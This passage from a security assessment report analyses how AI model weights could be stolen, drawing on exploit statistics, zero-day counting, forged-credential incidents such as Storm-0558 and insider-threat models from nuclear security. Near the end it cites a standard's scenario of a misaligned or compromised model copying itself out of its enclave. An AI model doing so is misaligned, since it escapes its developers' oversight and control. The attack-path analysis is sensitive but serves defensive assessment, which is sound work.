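Ablon and Bogart's 22-day figure is for skilled specialists. In 2026 Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked its model Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had almost never succeeded at building exploits on its own. In a separate post on exploit tests, Anthropic predicted that the expertise needed for this work would drop significantly as such models spread.

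Researchers disagree about whether the model improved more at finding unknown flaws or at building exploits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described finding unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in a June 2026 review and found a major advance in building exploits, but weaker public evidence of improvement in finding flaws.

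Some early users had doubts too. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that about 30% of the flaws that Mythos Preview and two other models flagged in Palo Alto Networks' products were false alarms, though the rate fell as the company taught the models about its systems. Mythos found one low-severity bug for Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, and raised several false alarms.

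False alarms are a bigger problem for a company that has to check every report than for an attacker, who needs only one real flaw and can test each candidate on a copy of the product, so they give an assessor little reassurance. Stenberg's result is more encouraging because it suggests that some well-examined programs may have few serious flaws left to find.

The Next Web reported in May 2026 that Google had found a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that it believed the group had developed with AI. Google alerted the software's maker before the group could carry out a planned mass attack.

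So far, AI's larger effect seems to be on flaws that are already public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) lists 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (main figures also reported in Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributed the increase to attackers turning published flaws into exploits faster "rather than a flood of new zero-days". That fits Epoch AI's view that the clearest gain is in building exploits, although Google's data would not include zero-days that nobody has detected.

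In one of Google's examples, an AI research agent found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which makes tools for controlling privileged access. The broker does that job in the five-barrier network. Within four days of the public announcement, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw, and within the week five more groups were exploiting it.

An assessor should treat a barrier that is waiting for a fix as if the attacker already had the exploit. If the maker publishes six urgent fixes a year, the site installs each one ten days after publication, and attackers can exploit each flaw after four, the barrier gives no delay for 36 days a year, or about a tenth of the time, not counting zero-days.

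### Counting exploits instead of minutes

Since nobody knows which unknown flaws exist, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed counting how many of them an attacker would need. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, developed the measure further. It starts from a map of the network, which lists the machines, the services that each one offers to others, and the connections between them. The assessor then assumes that every service could have an unknown flaw and lists the sequences of exploits that lead to the asset. In simplified notation, if d(q) is the number of different unknown flaws that sequence q requires, then

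k = the smallest d(q) over all sequences q that reach the asset

A network with k = 2 can withstand any attacker who has only one zero-day. Public, unpatched flaws don't count toward k, because anyone can use them. A flaw used on two machines in the same attack sequence counts once.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two internal machines behind a firewall. Machine 1 runs a web server and SSH, a standard program for remote login, and machine 2 runs only SSH. The firewall lets outsiders connect to machine 1 but not to machine 2. An outside attacker wants full control of machine 2. Machine 1 also has its own packet filter, a small program that decides which connections to accept. Under the open policy, the filter accepts everything. Under the restricted policy, it accepts SSH connections only from listed addresses, which don't include the attacker's.

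| Route to machine 2 | Flaws needed, open policy | Flaws needed, restricted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Web server on machine 1, then SSH on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SSH on machine 1, then SSH on machine 2 | 1 | 2 (packet filter and SSH) |
| Firewall, then SSH on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
| k | 1 | 2 |

If none of the services has a known flaw, a vulnerability scanner will report that the network is equally secure under both policies. Counting the distinct unknown exploits an attacker needs shows a difference, because under the open policy one SSH exploit is enough to take over both machines. The attacker runs it against machine 1, then from there against machine 2. Preparing the exploit is the hard part and reusing it takes only seconds, so two barriers that run the same software count as one.

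In the five-barrier network, an attacker without a password or inside help has to get past four barriers before copying can begin. k is 4 if all four run unrelated software, 3 if the gateway and the internal firewall come from the same maker and share code, and 1 if all four share an operating system flaw that the attacker can reach over the network. The experts' total of 360 minutes is the same in all three cases.

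Defenders can also use the count to decide which changes are worth making. In one of Wang and colleagues' case studies, three web servers run the same software and each leads directly to the protected machine. Running different software on each would leave k unchanged, because the attacker needs to break only one. In the two-machine network, confining the SSH program on machine 2 would raise k by one, because an attacker who took over the program would need another flaw to escape the confinement and gain full control of the machine.

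In another case study, Wang and colleagues start with a protected file server that has k = 2 and try a backup server in three places. In one place k remains 2. In another it falls to 1, because the backup sits behind a machine with a known flaw and can connect to the original. In the third it rises to 3, but only because they assume that the attacker has to take over both servers. That assumption makes sense for sabotage, where the backup would save the data. A thief of model weights needs only one copy and would go for the original, so k stays at 2 for theft, and a backup can never raise it.

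Wang and colleagues proved that finding the exact value of k is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the original method assumes a complete map of possible attacks. Checking whether k reaches a fixed threshold such as 3 is much easier. A weight store should have few enough machines and open services to make either calculation practical.

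### Two encryptors from different suppliers

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI companies, has written a similar idea into its draft rules for protecting AI models against the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026 draft) requires at least two network encryptors, which encrypt everything passing through them, on each long-distance link between sites that exchange data. The two must come from different suppliers and work in series, so that the data is encrypted twice. The draft follows the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two", and the stated reason is that one supplier's encryptor may have flaws in its firmware, hardware design, key management or protocol handling.

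Timeline analysis would show no benefit from this rule, because a spy who taps the cable can record the traffic and break the encryption elsewhere, like the thief with the encrypted file. The rule's only benefit is to increase the number of flaws the spy needs. A single flaw may be enough to expose traffic protected by one encryptor or by two of the same model, but the spy needs two flaws if the encryptors are unrelated.

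The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers. Wang and colleagues apply a stricter test, in which deciding whether two exploits are really different requires comparing the services and the software underneath them. Two manufacturers could buy the same chip or license the same encryption library, and a flaw there would defeat both devices. An assessor should therefore ask both suppliers for a list of components before counting the encryptors as two. The draft also reproduces a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the complexity added by diversity could lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations.

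Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether two encryptors in series, or any larger number, can secure a long-distance link against a state. The draft also bans direct network connections between weight enclaves, the isolated areas that hold the models. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media.

### When the attacker has many exploits

Requiring an attacker to have 2 or 3 exploits is reassuring only if exploits are scarce. The draft standard covers operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, used four zero-days to spread. In 2025, Google found several exploit chains on mobile devices that combined three or more flaws. If AI makes each exploit cheaper, attackers will be able to afford longer chains.

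Suppose the attacker has a working exploit for each product with independent probability p. In the two-machine network, every route needs the SSH exploit. Under the open policy that exploit is enough, so the attacker succeeds with probability p. Under the restricted policy the attacker also needs an exploit for at least one of the web server, the packet filter and the firewall, so the probability of success is p × (1 − (1 − p)³).

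| Chance of having an exploit for each product (p) | Open policy (k = 1) | Restricted policy (k = 2) | Two barriers in a row, no other route (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The restricted policy cuts the risk by almost three quarters when exploits are rare, but it hardly helps when the attacker has exploits for half of all products. The last two columns differ even though k is 2 in both, because k doesn't account for the number of alternative routes. The chances of having an exploit for each product probably aren't independent. A team that knows firewalls well, or an AI model that is good at finding one kind of flaw, is likely to have exploits for several similar products, so even the last column may be too optimistic.

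Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that a larger k is necessary when more zero-days are available, and they offered the measure for ranking networks without assigning a probability to any value of k. The ranking holds in the table, since the restricted policy is at least as good as the open one at every value of p. An administrator can therefore decide to restrict SSH connections without knowing how many exploits a foreign state has, but can't conclude that the network is safe because k is 3.

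The size of an attacker's stock also matters less than whether it matches the target. An attacker with 69 exploits for phones, browsers and office software may have none for a particular encryptor. The chance p therefore varies from barrier to barrier, and defenders can influence it. It is probably highest at the gateway, because state groups favour edge devices. It should be lower for a small program that its makers have searched thoroughly for flaws with the same AI tools that attackers use. If p is 0.1 at each of four barriers in a row, the attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through them all. If p is 0.9 at each, the chance is about two in three.

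For the most capable attackers, the assessor may have no good reason to choose a low value of p. The count is then of little use, and the minutes that remain after each exploit matter more. The minutes are also misleading on their own, because a long timeline can depend on one piece of software used at every barrier. For each barrier, an assessor should record the software it depends on, including the operating system, and the delay left if the attacker has an exploit for that software. If several barriers share software, the assessor should remove their delay together.

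The assessor still has to decide how many different exploits to assume the attacker has. One may be reasonable for a criminal group. For a leading state, Stuxnet is a precedent for assuming four, which equals the number of barriers protecting the weights in the example network.

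## When a stolen or forged credential opens a barrier

An attacker with a stolen credential, unlike one with an exploit, uses a login page as its programmers intended. The page checks the password and lets the attacker through as fast as it would the employee, and the log records the login as the employee's.

A valid login cuts the barrier's delay to a few seconds. It also brings the barrier's detection probability close to zero, because the barrier's own alarms mostly respond to failures such as wrong passwords and blocked connections.

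At Gordon and Wyss's facility, which has a fence, a portal and a vault, the probability of interruption was about 0.66 with a 15-minute response. If an attacker breaks through the portal instantly but still has a 70% chance of setting off its sensor, the probability falls to about 0.11. If the attacker uses a valid badge, they also get through instantly and the sensor has nothing to detect, so the probability falls to about 0.06. Most of the drop comes from losing the portal's 20 minutes of delay, because responders to an alarm at the fence also needed that time to arrive.

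Defenders can still look for logins that are valid but unusual, such as one from a new country at 3 a.m. If 3,000 employees each log in once a day and a rule flags 1% of the logins, analysts get 30 false alerts a day. If the rule flags the intruder's login half the time and the analysts follow up on one alert in ten, the probability of detection is 0.05.

Attackers can collect credentials in bulk before an attack. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the thefts took 10 days. An assessor can't rule out that some employee's login is already for sale.

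### One login for several barriers

Single sign-on lets an employee log in once and then use many systems. The employee proves their identity to a central identity system, which issues a token, a piece of data containing their identity and an expiry time, and signs it with a secret signing key. Each service checks the signature and lets the employee in without asking for a password.

An attacker who steals one employee's token can use whatever that employee can use until the token expires. An administrator's session on the identity system is more valuable, because the attacker can create accounts, reset passwords and grant rights. The signing key is the most valuable, because its holder can forge a token for any user without contacting the identity system. No login takes place, so the login page's defences don't apply.

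If a gateway, an access broker and a file store all accept tokens signed with the same key, an attacker with that key passes all three. The assessor should then calculate a separate total for each credential c that an attacker might hold:

timeline total given c = sum of the delays at barriers that do not accept c

Average delay doesn't reflect the added risk when barriers share a credential. Suppose three barriers each delay an attacker by 60 minutes, the response takes 100 minutes, and the attacker has an independent 10% chance of holding each credential. The average delay is 162 minutes whether the barriers use three separate credentials or share one. But the attacker's chance of beating the response rises from 2.8% with separate credentials, where they need at least two of the three, to 10% with a shared one.

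Single sign-on can still be the better choice. If the company protects its one login well enough to cut the chance of theft to 2%, the attacker beats the response less often than with three weaker logins. Defenders can also cut off an intruder everywhere at once.

Some shared credentials belong to suppliers. Attackers used one credential from a backup service to sign in to the Microsoft systems of 173 customers, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365* (2026).

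One system may also trust another in a way that login diagrams don't show. The password manager company 1Password (2026) disclosed that an attacker got into an employee's account on the code-hosting site GitHub and used it to push malicious code to backend services. The code downloaded customers' account information. The stolen account was meant for writing code, but in effect it also gave access to the backend, so an assessor would have been wrong to credit the backend's own login with a delay.

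### Storm-0558 and the key from 2016

The best-documented case of a forged credential is the 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes how Storm-0558, a group that several investigators tied to China, read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

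The group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed. The company replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped altogether after a major outage linked to the process, and it had no alert for keys that were too old.

The key should have worked only for consumer email. At customers' request, Microsoft had published a combined list of the keys for consumer and enterprise accounts, but it had not adequately updated the software that services used to tell the two kinds of key apart, so enterprise email accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The stolen key and this unknown flaw together let the group open essentially any mailbox on the service.

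| Barrier | Why it gave no delay |
|---|---|
| Password and any second factor | A service asks for a token after login, and the group wrote its own tokens |
| Retirement date of the key | Microsoft had postponed it |
| Separation of consumer and enterprise accounts | The enterprise service accepted the consumer key |
| Microsoft's identity system | The group did not need to contact it |

The group did the hard work before the attack. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key but had not determined which was right by the end of the review. It knew that the group had entered its corporate network in 2021 by copying and reusing an engineer's login token. Microsoft suspected that this intrusion was connected to how the group got the key, but had no direct evidence. If the two were connected, the group's preparation began about two years before the attack.

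The earliest access investigators could date was on May 15, 2023, but the intrusion may have begun earlier, because the logs typically went back only 30 days. The group kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion when the US State Department detected it on June 15 and called Microsoft the next day.

The State Department had written its own rule, which staff called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The rule had produced false alarms before, and normal activity could have triggered this alert too, but the analysts investigated anyway. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later re-enacted the theft and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in that log.

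The detection therefore came from the mailbox, after every barrier had let the intruders in. On a network that stores model weights, the equivalent is an alert on who reads the weight files and with which program, because an attacker with a perfect credential still has to read them.

The response was slow partly because Microsoft first assumed that the group had used ordinary stolen credentials or compromised devices. Following Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days gathering victims' devices. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24, eight days after State's call, but it also says the forged tokens were not discovered to be forged until June 26. State told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes from June 13 to June 20, so they kept reading for four days after the call. They took about 60,000 emails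 from State alone.

An assessor should include the time for this kind of diagnosis in the response time. Resetting the victims' passwords would not have stopped the group, since it wasn't using them. Once Microsoft cancelled the key, the group almost immediately turned to phishing, which suggests that it had no second way in.

### Cases at AI developers and their suppliers

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code repository. The case shows the risk of a shared sign-on, although it did not begin with a stolen credential. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how the researchers first took over OpenAI's public help forum through a flaw in image-processing software. Users log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a second flaw, in OpenAI's sign-on system, let the researchers take over the ChatGPT accounts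 of employees who used the forum. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the internal repository, so the researchers could submit a proposed change there.

According to the published times, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers reported the forum flaw. The researchers submitted the proposed change roughly 5 to 7 hours after that report, so the remaining delay was shorter than OpenAI's response, even though the intruders themselves had given an unusually clear alarm. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have fixed the flaw before confirming it, and a bug report goes through a different process from an intrusion alert.

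Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, notes that the same sign-on system manages employees' access to sensitive internal systems. How close the researchers came to model weights is unknown. According to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, they neither read the source code nor tested how much further they could go. Plumb also notes that coding agents can have broad, persistent access. An assessor therefore has to list each connected agent as a credential holder.

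Attackers used stolen credentials in the October 2026 breach of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that on October 6 Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials. The attackers used Fireworks' valid credentials to enter a cloud environment that Uber, a customer, had built for Fireworks, and read drivers' licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. Uber's notices to US states list at least 7,870 affected people in three states, according to *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (Bureau of AI, 2026).

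One credential also led to others. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of its coding agents' records. Those records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

A second intrusion followed on October 23 and 24. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the attackers came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that the data exposed in the breaches included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Neither account shows that the attackers used stolen credentials to reach those weights.

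How soon the customers responded depended on when Fireworks told them. Notion, a software company, says in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that it heard on the evening of November 2 and had disconnected its systems by the next morning. Its response took about half a day but came nine days after the second intrusion.

Defenders have more time if they notice that a credential has been stolen before anyone uses it. In May 2026, malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers through an attack on TanStack, a set of web development tools. The Hacker News reported that the malware took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories, and that OpenAI isolated the affected machines and accounts. The defenders could cancel credentials while the attackers were still preparing.

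### How often intrusions begin with a valid login

Mandiant found that 9% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 began with stolen credentials and 32% with exploits, according to SecurityWeek. Voice phishing accounted for 11%, earlier compromises by other attackers for 10% and email phishing for 6%.

The 9% figure is probably too low an estimate of how often attackers get in with someone else's login. Phishing often aims to obtain a password or session, and an attacker who buys access from another group may receive a working account. Counting all of those cases would bring the share to 36%, which is too high because some phishing delivers malware instead. The percentages also cover only cases where investigators could identify how the attacker got in, as Help Net Security notes. A normal-looking login is harder to identify than a crashed gateway, and the training organization SANS has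 suggested that stolen credentials may be underreported.

Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives a much larger figure, with identity weaknesses playing a material role in almost 90% of the company's investigations. This includes weaknesses at any stage of an attack, such as poorly managed permissions, so it isn't the share of intrusions that began with a stolen password. It is still useful for a timeline, because an attacker who enters through an exploit may then find credentials for the next barriers.

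Both companies see only the intrusions that clients discover and pay them to investigate, so neither percentage is the probability that an attacker holds a login for a particular weight store. Kutscher adds that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, and 122 days in espionage cases. An assessor needs evidence from the site itself to assume that an alarm will follow a valid login within the hour.

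### Measures that restore delay or detection

A measure restores delay if it makes the attacker do something during the attack that the stolen credential doesn't cover. It restores detection if that extra step, or the use of the credential itself, looks different from an employee's normal work. Many common measures help against some kinds of theft but not others.

| Measure | Attacker has a password | Attacker has a live session | Attacker has the signing key |
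|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout after wrong guesses | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Hardware key required at login | Blocks the login | No effect | No effect |
| Session tied to one device | No effect | Attacker has to work through that device | No effect |
| Short sessions | No effect | Less time to finish | No effect |
| Register of issued tokens | No effect | No effect | Exposes forged tokens |
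| Fresh approval by another person | Adds a wait and a chance of detection | Adds a wait and a chance of detection | Adds both only if approval uses a separate key |
| Alerts on unusual file access | Adds a chance of detection | Adds a chance of detection | Adds a chance of detection |

A hardware security key keeps its secret inside a chip, so an attacker can't copy it months ahead of an attack. But after login, the employee's browser holds a session token that malware on the laptop may be able to copy. Tying the session to the laptop stops a copied token from working on another machine, but an attacker who controls the laptop can still work through it while the employee is logged in.

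Defenders can also keep signing keys inside a hardware device. An intruder who reaches the device can still ask it to sign tokens, but has to stay connected, and the defenders can log every request. The intruder then has to forge tokens during the attack instead of during preparation, which takes time and can raise an alarm.

A short session can expire before an attacker who steals it finishes. Suppose a session lasts 8 hours, the attacker steals it at a random moment, and the remaining work takes 2 hours. The attacker has a 75% chance of finishing before it expires. With a 1-hour session, the attacker never finishes if renewal requires something they don't have. If the system renews sessions automatically, a short session adds no delay. The assessor should also check whether a file transfer stops when the session expires, because some services check the token only when the transfer starts.

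Regularly replacing signing keys works similarly. The 2016 key would have been useless in 2023 if Microsoft had retired it on schedule. But replacement does little against an intruder who can steal the next key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Google gives tokens a unique identifier where possible and records each one in a database, so a service can check that Google issued it. A forged token would have no entry. Amazon's cloud service signs each request separately, so someone who copies a signed request can only repeat that action. The Board also recommended limiting what each key can access, in some cases to a single customer. For a weight store, that would mean a signing key that no other system uses, so that stealing a key from the company's email or forum doesn't remove the store's delay.

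An invalidated key can help defenders detect attackers. After Microsoft invalidated the 2016 key, no legitimate system used it, so every further attempt to sign with it came from the attackers. Defenders can get a similar signal by planting credentials that no employee has any reason to use.

**Fresh approval.** A system can require a new approval for a sensitive action, such as reading the weight files, even from someone already logged in. If the same session can grant the approval, the attacker can approve the request with one more click. The request has to go to another person through a system that doesn't accept the same sign-on, and it has to state what the requester wants to do.

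If the quickest approvers respond within 20 seconds, waiting for approval adds only 20 seconds of delay. The larger benefit is that a second person sees the request and can call the employee named on it. This helps only if the second person isn't working with the attacker.

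## When an insider cooperates

An outsider who logs in with an employee's password gets that employee's access. An employee who joins the attack also knows how the site works and can often give other people instructions. Nuclear security faced this problem long before AI developers did. Durán (2010) writes in *Probabilistic Basis and Assessment Methodology for Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Materials* that in the late 1970s the US Department of Energy had a method for judging whether a plant's accounting would reveal theft by a knowledgeable employee. Durán adds that successful attacks on secure facilities almost always involve a willing insider.

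*Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, lists three advantages an insider may have. Access is authorized entry to places, equipment and computer systems, including remote entry. Authority is the power to carry out operations and direct other staff. Knowledge covers the layout, procedures and how guards respond. One of these can be enough, since a manager at headquarters who rarely visits the plant could still issue a false delivery order.

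An insider can change every input to the timeline calculation. A passive insider, who only supplies information, saves the attacker the time of exploring the site. An active insider can remove delay by opening a door, or detection by disabling an alarm. An insider among the responders can slow the response, for example by reporting a fake emergency. The IAEA therefore advises sites to assume, when writing response procedures, that a responder could be an adversary.

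### Barriers the insider normally passes

Duggan and Scharmer (2012), in *New Approach for Analyzing the Insider Threat*, describe how an analyst can fit an insider into the usual model of a site. At each barrier where the insider has normal access, the analyst sets detection probability and delay to zero. At every other barrier, the analyst treats the insider as an outsider.

An insider can greatly reduce the probability of interruption even at a simple site. At Gordon and Wyss's facility, which has a fence, a portal and a vault, an outsider has about a 0.66 probability of being interrupted if the response takes 15 minutes. An employee who works beyond the portal but has no access to the vault passes the first two barriers unnoticed, so only the vault's 9-minute delay and its sensor remain. The sensor detects half of such attempts, but with only 4.5 minutes left for a 15-minute response,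 so the probability of interruption falls below 0.01. In the five-barrier network, the same rule removes the delay of every barrier that the employee passes on a normal working day.

Duggan and Scharmer tell analysts to assume that anyone with access also knows enough to use it, so an analyst has to treat a janitor with access to the reactor as able to operate it. Temporary access without an escort counts as normal access. To go beyond their own access, insiders have to use an outsider's methods or find another insider.

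### Evaluating insiders without a probability

Duggan and Scharmer decline to calculate a detection or interruption probability for insiders. Most safeguards against insiders are procedures, such as the two-person rule, under which nobody works alone with the material. They argue that nobody can test these procedures statistically, because a colleague's alertness varies with the day, the person and how close the two colleagues are. They still recommend small tests of one procedure at a time.

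They propose five steps in place of the calculation. The right-hand column translates each step to a network that stores model weights.

| Step | At a nuclear site | At a weight store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Group people by access | Use the badge and key records to list who can enter where | List everyone whose account or code can read the weights |
| 2. Find the targets and routes | Include the alarm station, and drop walls that an insider would have to break like anyone else | Include the identity system, the logs and the approval tool |
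| 3. Choose technical measures | Work outward from each target, setting entry checks, searches and surveillance | Limit which programs can read the files, and set alerts on reading |
| 4. Choose procedures | Review how people get access, what stops one person acting alone, and who checks the records | Review the same three things |
| 5. Apply both consistently | Give similar targets the same protection | Protect every copy of the weights equally |

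In the first step, the areas where staff manage access lists need a higher level of protection than the areas those lists control, because someone who can edit a list can grant themselves normal access to any area it controls. The order of the third and fourth steps also matters, because Duggan and Scharmer want hardware to do as much as it can before anyone relies on a procedure.

Analysts use this approach to judge whether the combined measures leave an insider a chance to act unobserved. It is good at finding forgotten targets, but it can't show how much a new measure helps or which of two measures to buy.

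### Treating routine checks as sensors

Durán takes the opposite view and puts probabilities on insider theft. Nuclear plants constantly count and weigh their material, and Durán treats each of these checks as a sensor that may detect a loss. To succeed, the insider has to move material out through the site's layers before a check reveals that it is missing.

The detection probabilities come from a handbook of human error at nuclear power plants. Durán matches each accounting task to a similar operator task and uses that task's error rate. An operator who checks routine work against written instructions misses an error about 10% of the time, so a daily administrative check gets a detection probability of 0.90. A physical inventory gets 0.99, and a second person checking a routine transfer gets only 0.50.

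People who miss something once tend to miss it again. If F is the probability that the previous check failed, the next one fails with probability

(1 + aF) / (a + 1)

where a measures how independent the checks are. At a = 0, a checker who missed the loss yesterday will certainly miss it today. At a = 6, which the handbook calls moderate dependence, the chance of catching the loss shrinks by a seventh with each repeat. As a grows without limit, every check is a fresh start.

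The probability of timely detection is then a sum over the days of the theft:

P = Σ (chance that a check first reveals the loss on day n) × (chance that the material is still inside at the start of day n)

In Durán's example, a daily check has a 0.02 chance of noticing the loss, and the insider is equally likely to carry the material out on any of 30 days. If the checks are moderately dependent, the day 2 check has a 0.017 chance of noticing the loss. Multiplying this by the chance that the day 1 check missed it (0.98) and the chance that the material is still there (0.967) gives 0.016 for day 2. The total over the 30 days is 0.106. It is 0.258 if the checks are independent, for example because a different person does them each day, and 0.020 if they are completely dependent.

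Durán also models a thief who performs the site's own checks. With a typical set of checks and a theft that takes up to ten days, the site loses the material with probability 0.009. If the thief performs both daily checks and falsifies them, the probability rises to 0.145, because only a check done every third day can still reveal the loss. If someone else performs one of the daily checks, the probability returns to 0.009.

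The checks are less likely to stop a faster theft. When the insider has an 80% chance each day of finding a good moment to move the material through a layer, the site loses it with probability 0.847, even if the checks work about 95% of the time on the first day. At a 50% daily chance, the loss probability is 0.480. At 20%, Durán prints 0.004, but the probabilities listed beside it for outcomes where the site succeeds add up to 0.896, so the loss probability should be 0.104. Durán concludes that the method suits slow or interrupted thefts, and that analysts can treat a sudden theft as an outsider's escape.

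### Which approach suits model weights

Durán's absolute figures are weak evidence because the handbook's operators look for honest mistakes, such as a valve left open, whereas a thief hides the loss from the checker. A daily check probably catches a thief much less than 90% of the time, and nobody has measured how much less. Comparisons are more reliable, since a thief who checks their own theft is a greater danger than one whose colleague does the checking, whatever the true error rate. An assessor can use Duggan and Scharmer's steps to find the people and targets, then Durán's model to compare ways of dividing the work. Neither gives a probability of interruption suitable for a safety claim.

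A thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place, so an inventory of the weight store would find every file present and unchanged. The nearest equivalent to material accounting is to regularly compare the record of who read the files with the list of approved jobs. This works only if the system records every read and the people who can read the weights can't edit the record. An administrator who can do both is like Durán's thief who does the daily checks.

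### Time on the insider's side

An outsider inside a network is in a hurry because every minute there brings a chance of discovery, whereas an insider is supposed to be there. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt theft, in which the insider takes everything at once, from protracted theft, in which they repeatedly take amounts too small to notice. An insider may also do one suspicious thing and wait to see whether anyone reacts, or set off an alarm to see how quickly the guards come. The IAEA therefore warns in its guide that a path or timeline "may or may not be relevant" to an insider analysis.

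Suppose an employee with normal access wants to copy one terabyte out of the five-barrier network over 90 days. That is about 11 gigabytes a day, which the 1.1 Gbit/s connection carries in 81 seconds. If each transfer independently has a 1% chance of causing an alarm that someone acts on, the chance of at least one such alarm is 60%. That chance falls to about 7% at moderate dependence in Durán's formula, and to 1% at complete dependence. An automatic rule is closer to complete dependence, because a rule that does not flag one 11-gigabyte transfer will not flag the next 89.

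After an alarm, the assessor should credit only the time the insider would need to finish the theft in a rush, because an insider who learns of the alarm can stop being careful. If the alarm comes halfway through, the remaining 500 gigabytes would take 45 days at the careful pace but an hour at full speed, and the response in that example takes three hours.

Insiders can also choose when the response is slowest. If defenders need 1 hour on most days but 10 hours on ten public holidays a year, the average is about 1.2 hours. Someone attacking on a random day would usually face the 1-hour response, but an employee who has seen the holiday rota can pick a day when it takes 10. For insiders, an assessor should enter the longest response time that the staff schedule allows.

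The IAEA adds that, in computer systems, delay may not work at all against an insider whose existing credentials give privileged access. It recommends prevention and especially detection and response.

### The Google engineer

The most thoroughly reported insider theft at an AI company involved documents. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that US authorities arrested Linwei Ding, a software engineer, and accused him of stealing from Google while secretly working with two companies in China. Ding had joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that makes AI chips more efficient, according to court records cited in Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). Prosecutors said he took confidential information about Google's AI chips, graphics processors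 and networking hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that a jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 after three hours of deliberation.

A Justice Department official said Ding had "abused his privileged access", according to The Washington Times (2026). Under Duggan and Scharmer's rule, the barriers around anything he could normally open would add no delay. Copying would have added almost none either. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* refers to thousands of pages. As plain text, 5,000 pages take up about 15 megabytes, which the connection in the five-barrier example would carry in about a tenth of a second.

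A terabyte of weights is harder to carry off than algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. In a later report on protecting those insights, RAND notes that developers can centralize and secure weights, while insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An assessor who finds a long timeline for stealing the weights should not assume the same timeline for the research that produced them.

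### Who can read the weights

In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues identify four kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training a model, running it, fine-tuning it, and studying its internal workings. The systems that do this work are inside the weight enclaves and run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. The draft bans interactive coding there, so researchers can read the weights only by submitting a program.

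This moves some of the risk to anyone who can approve or sign a program for the enclave, since they may be able to let the weights out even if they have never logged in there. Duggan and Scharmer's first step should therefore cover reviewers, holders of signing keys, and administrators of the systems that build the software.

The list may also include AI models. The draft describes a distinct form of insider threat in which a misaligned or compromised model tries to copy itself out, although this version has no measures specific to it. If a coding agent can normally read a file, the assessor should assume the barriers around that file cause the agent no delay, just as for an employee with the same access.

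### What two-person approval adds

Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to approve critical operations on protected models. At least one must be a custodian, a member of the most heavily vetted staff group. The draft suggests enforcing this with cryptography, so that each person holds only part of a secret, or with software that waits for both approvals. Two authorized people must also be present in the secure rooms at all times.

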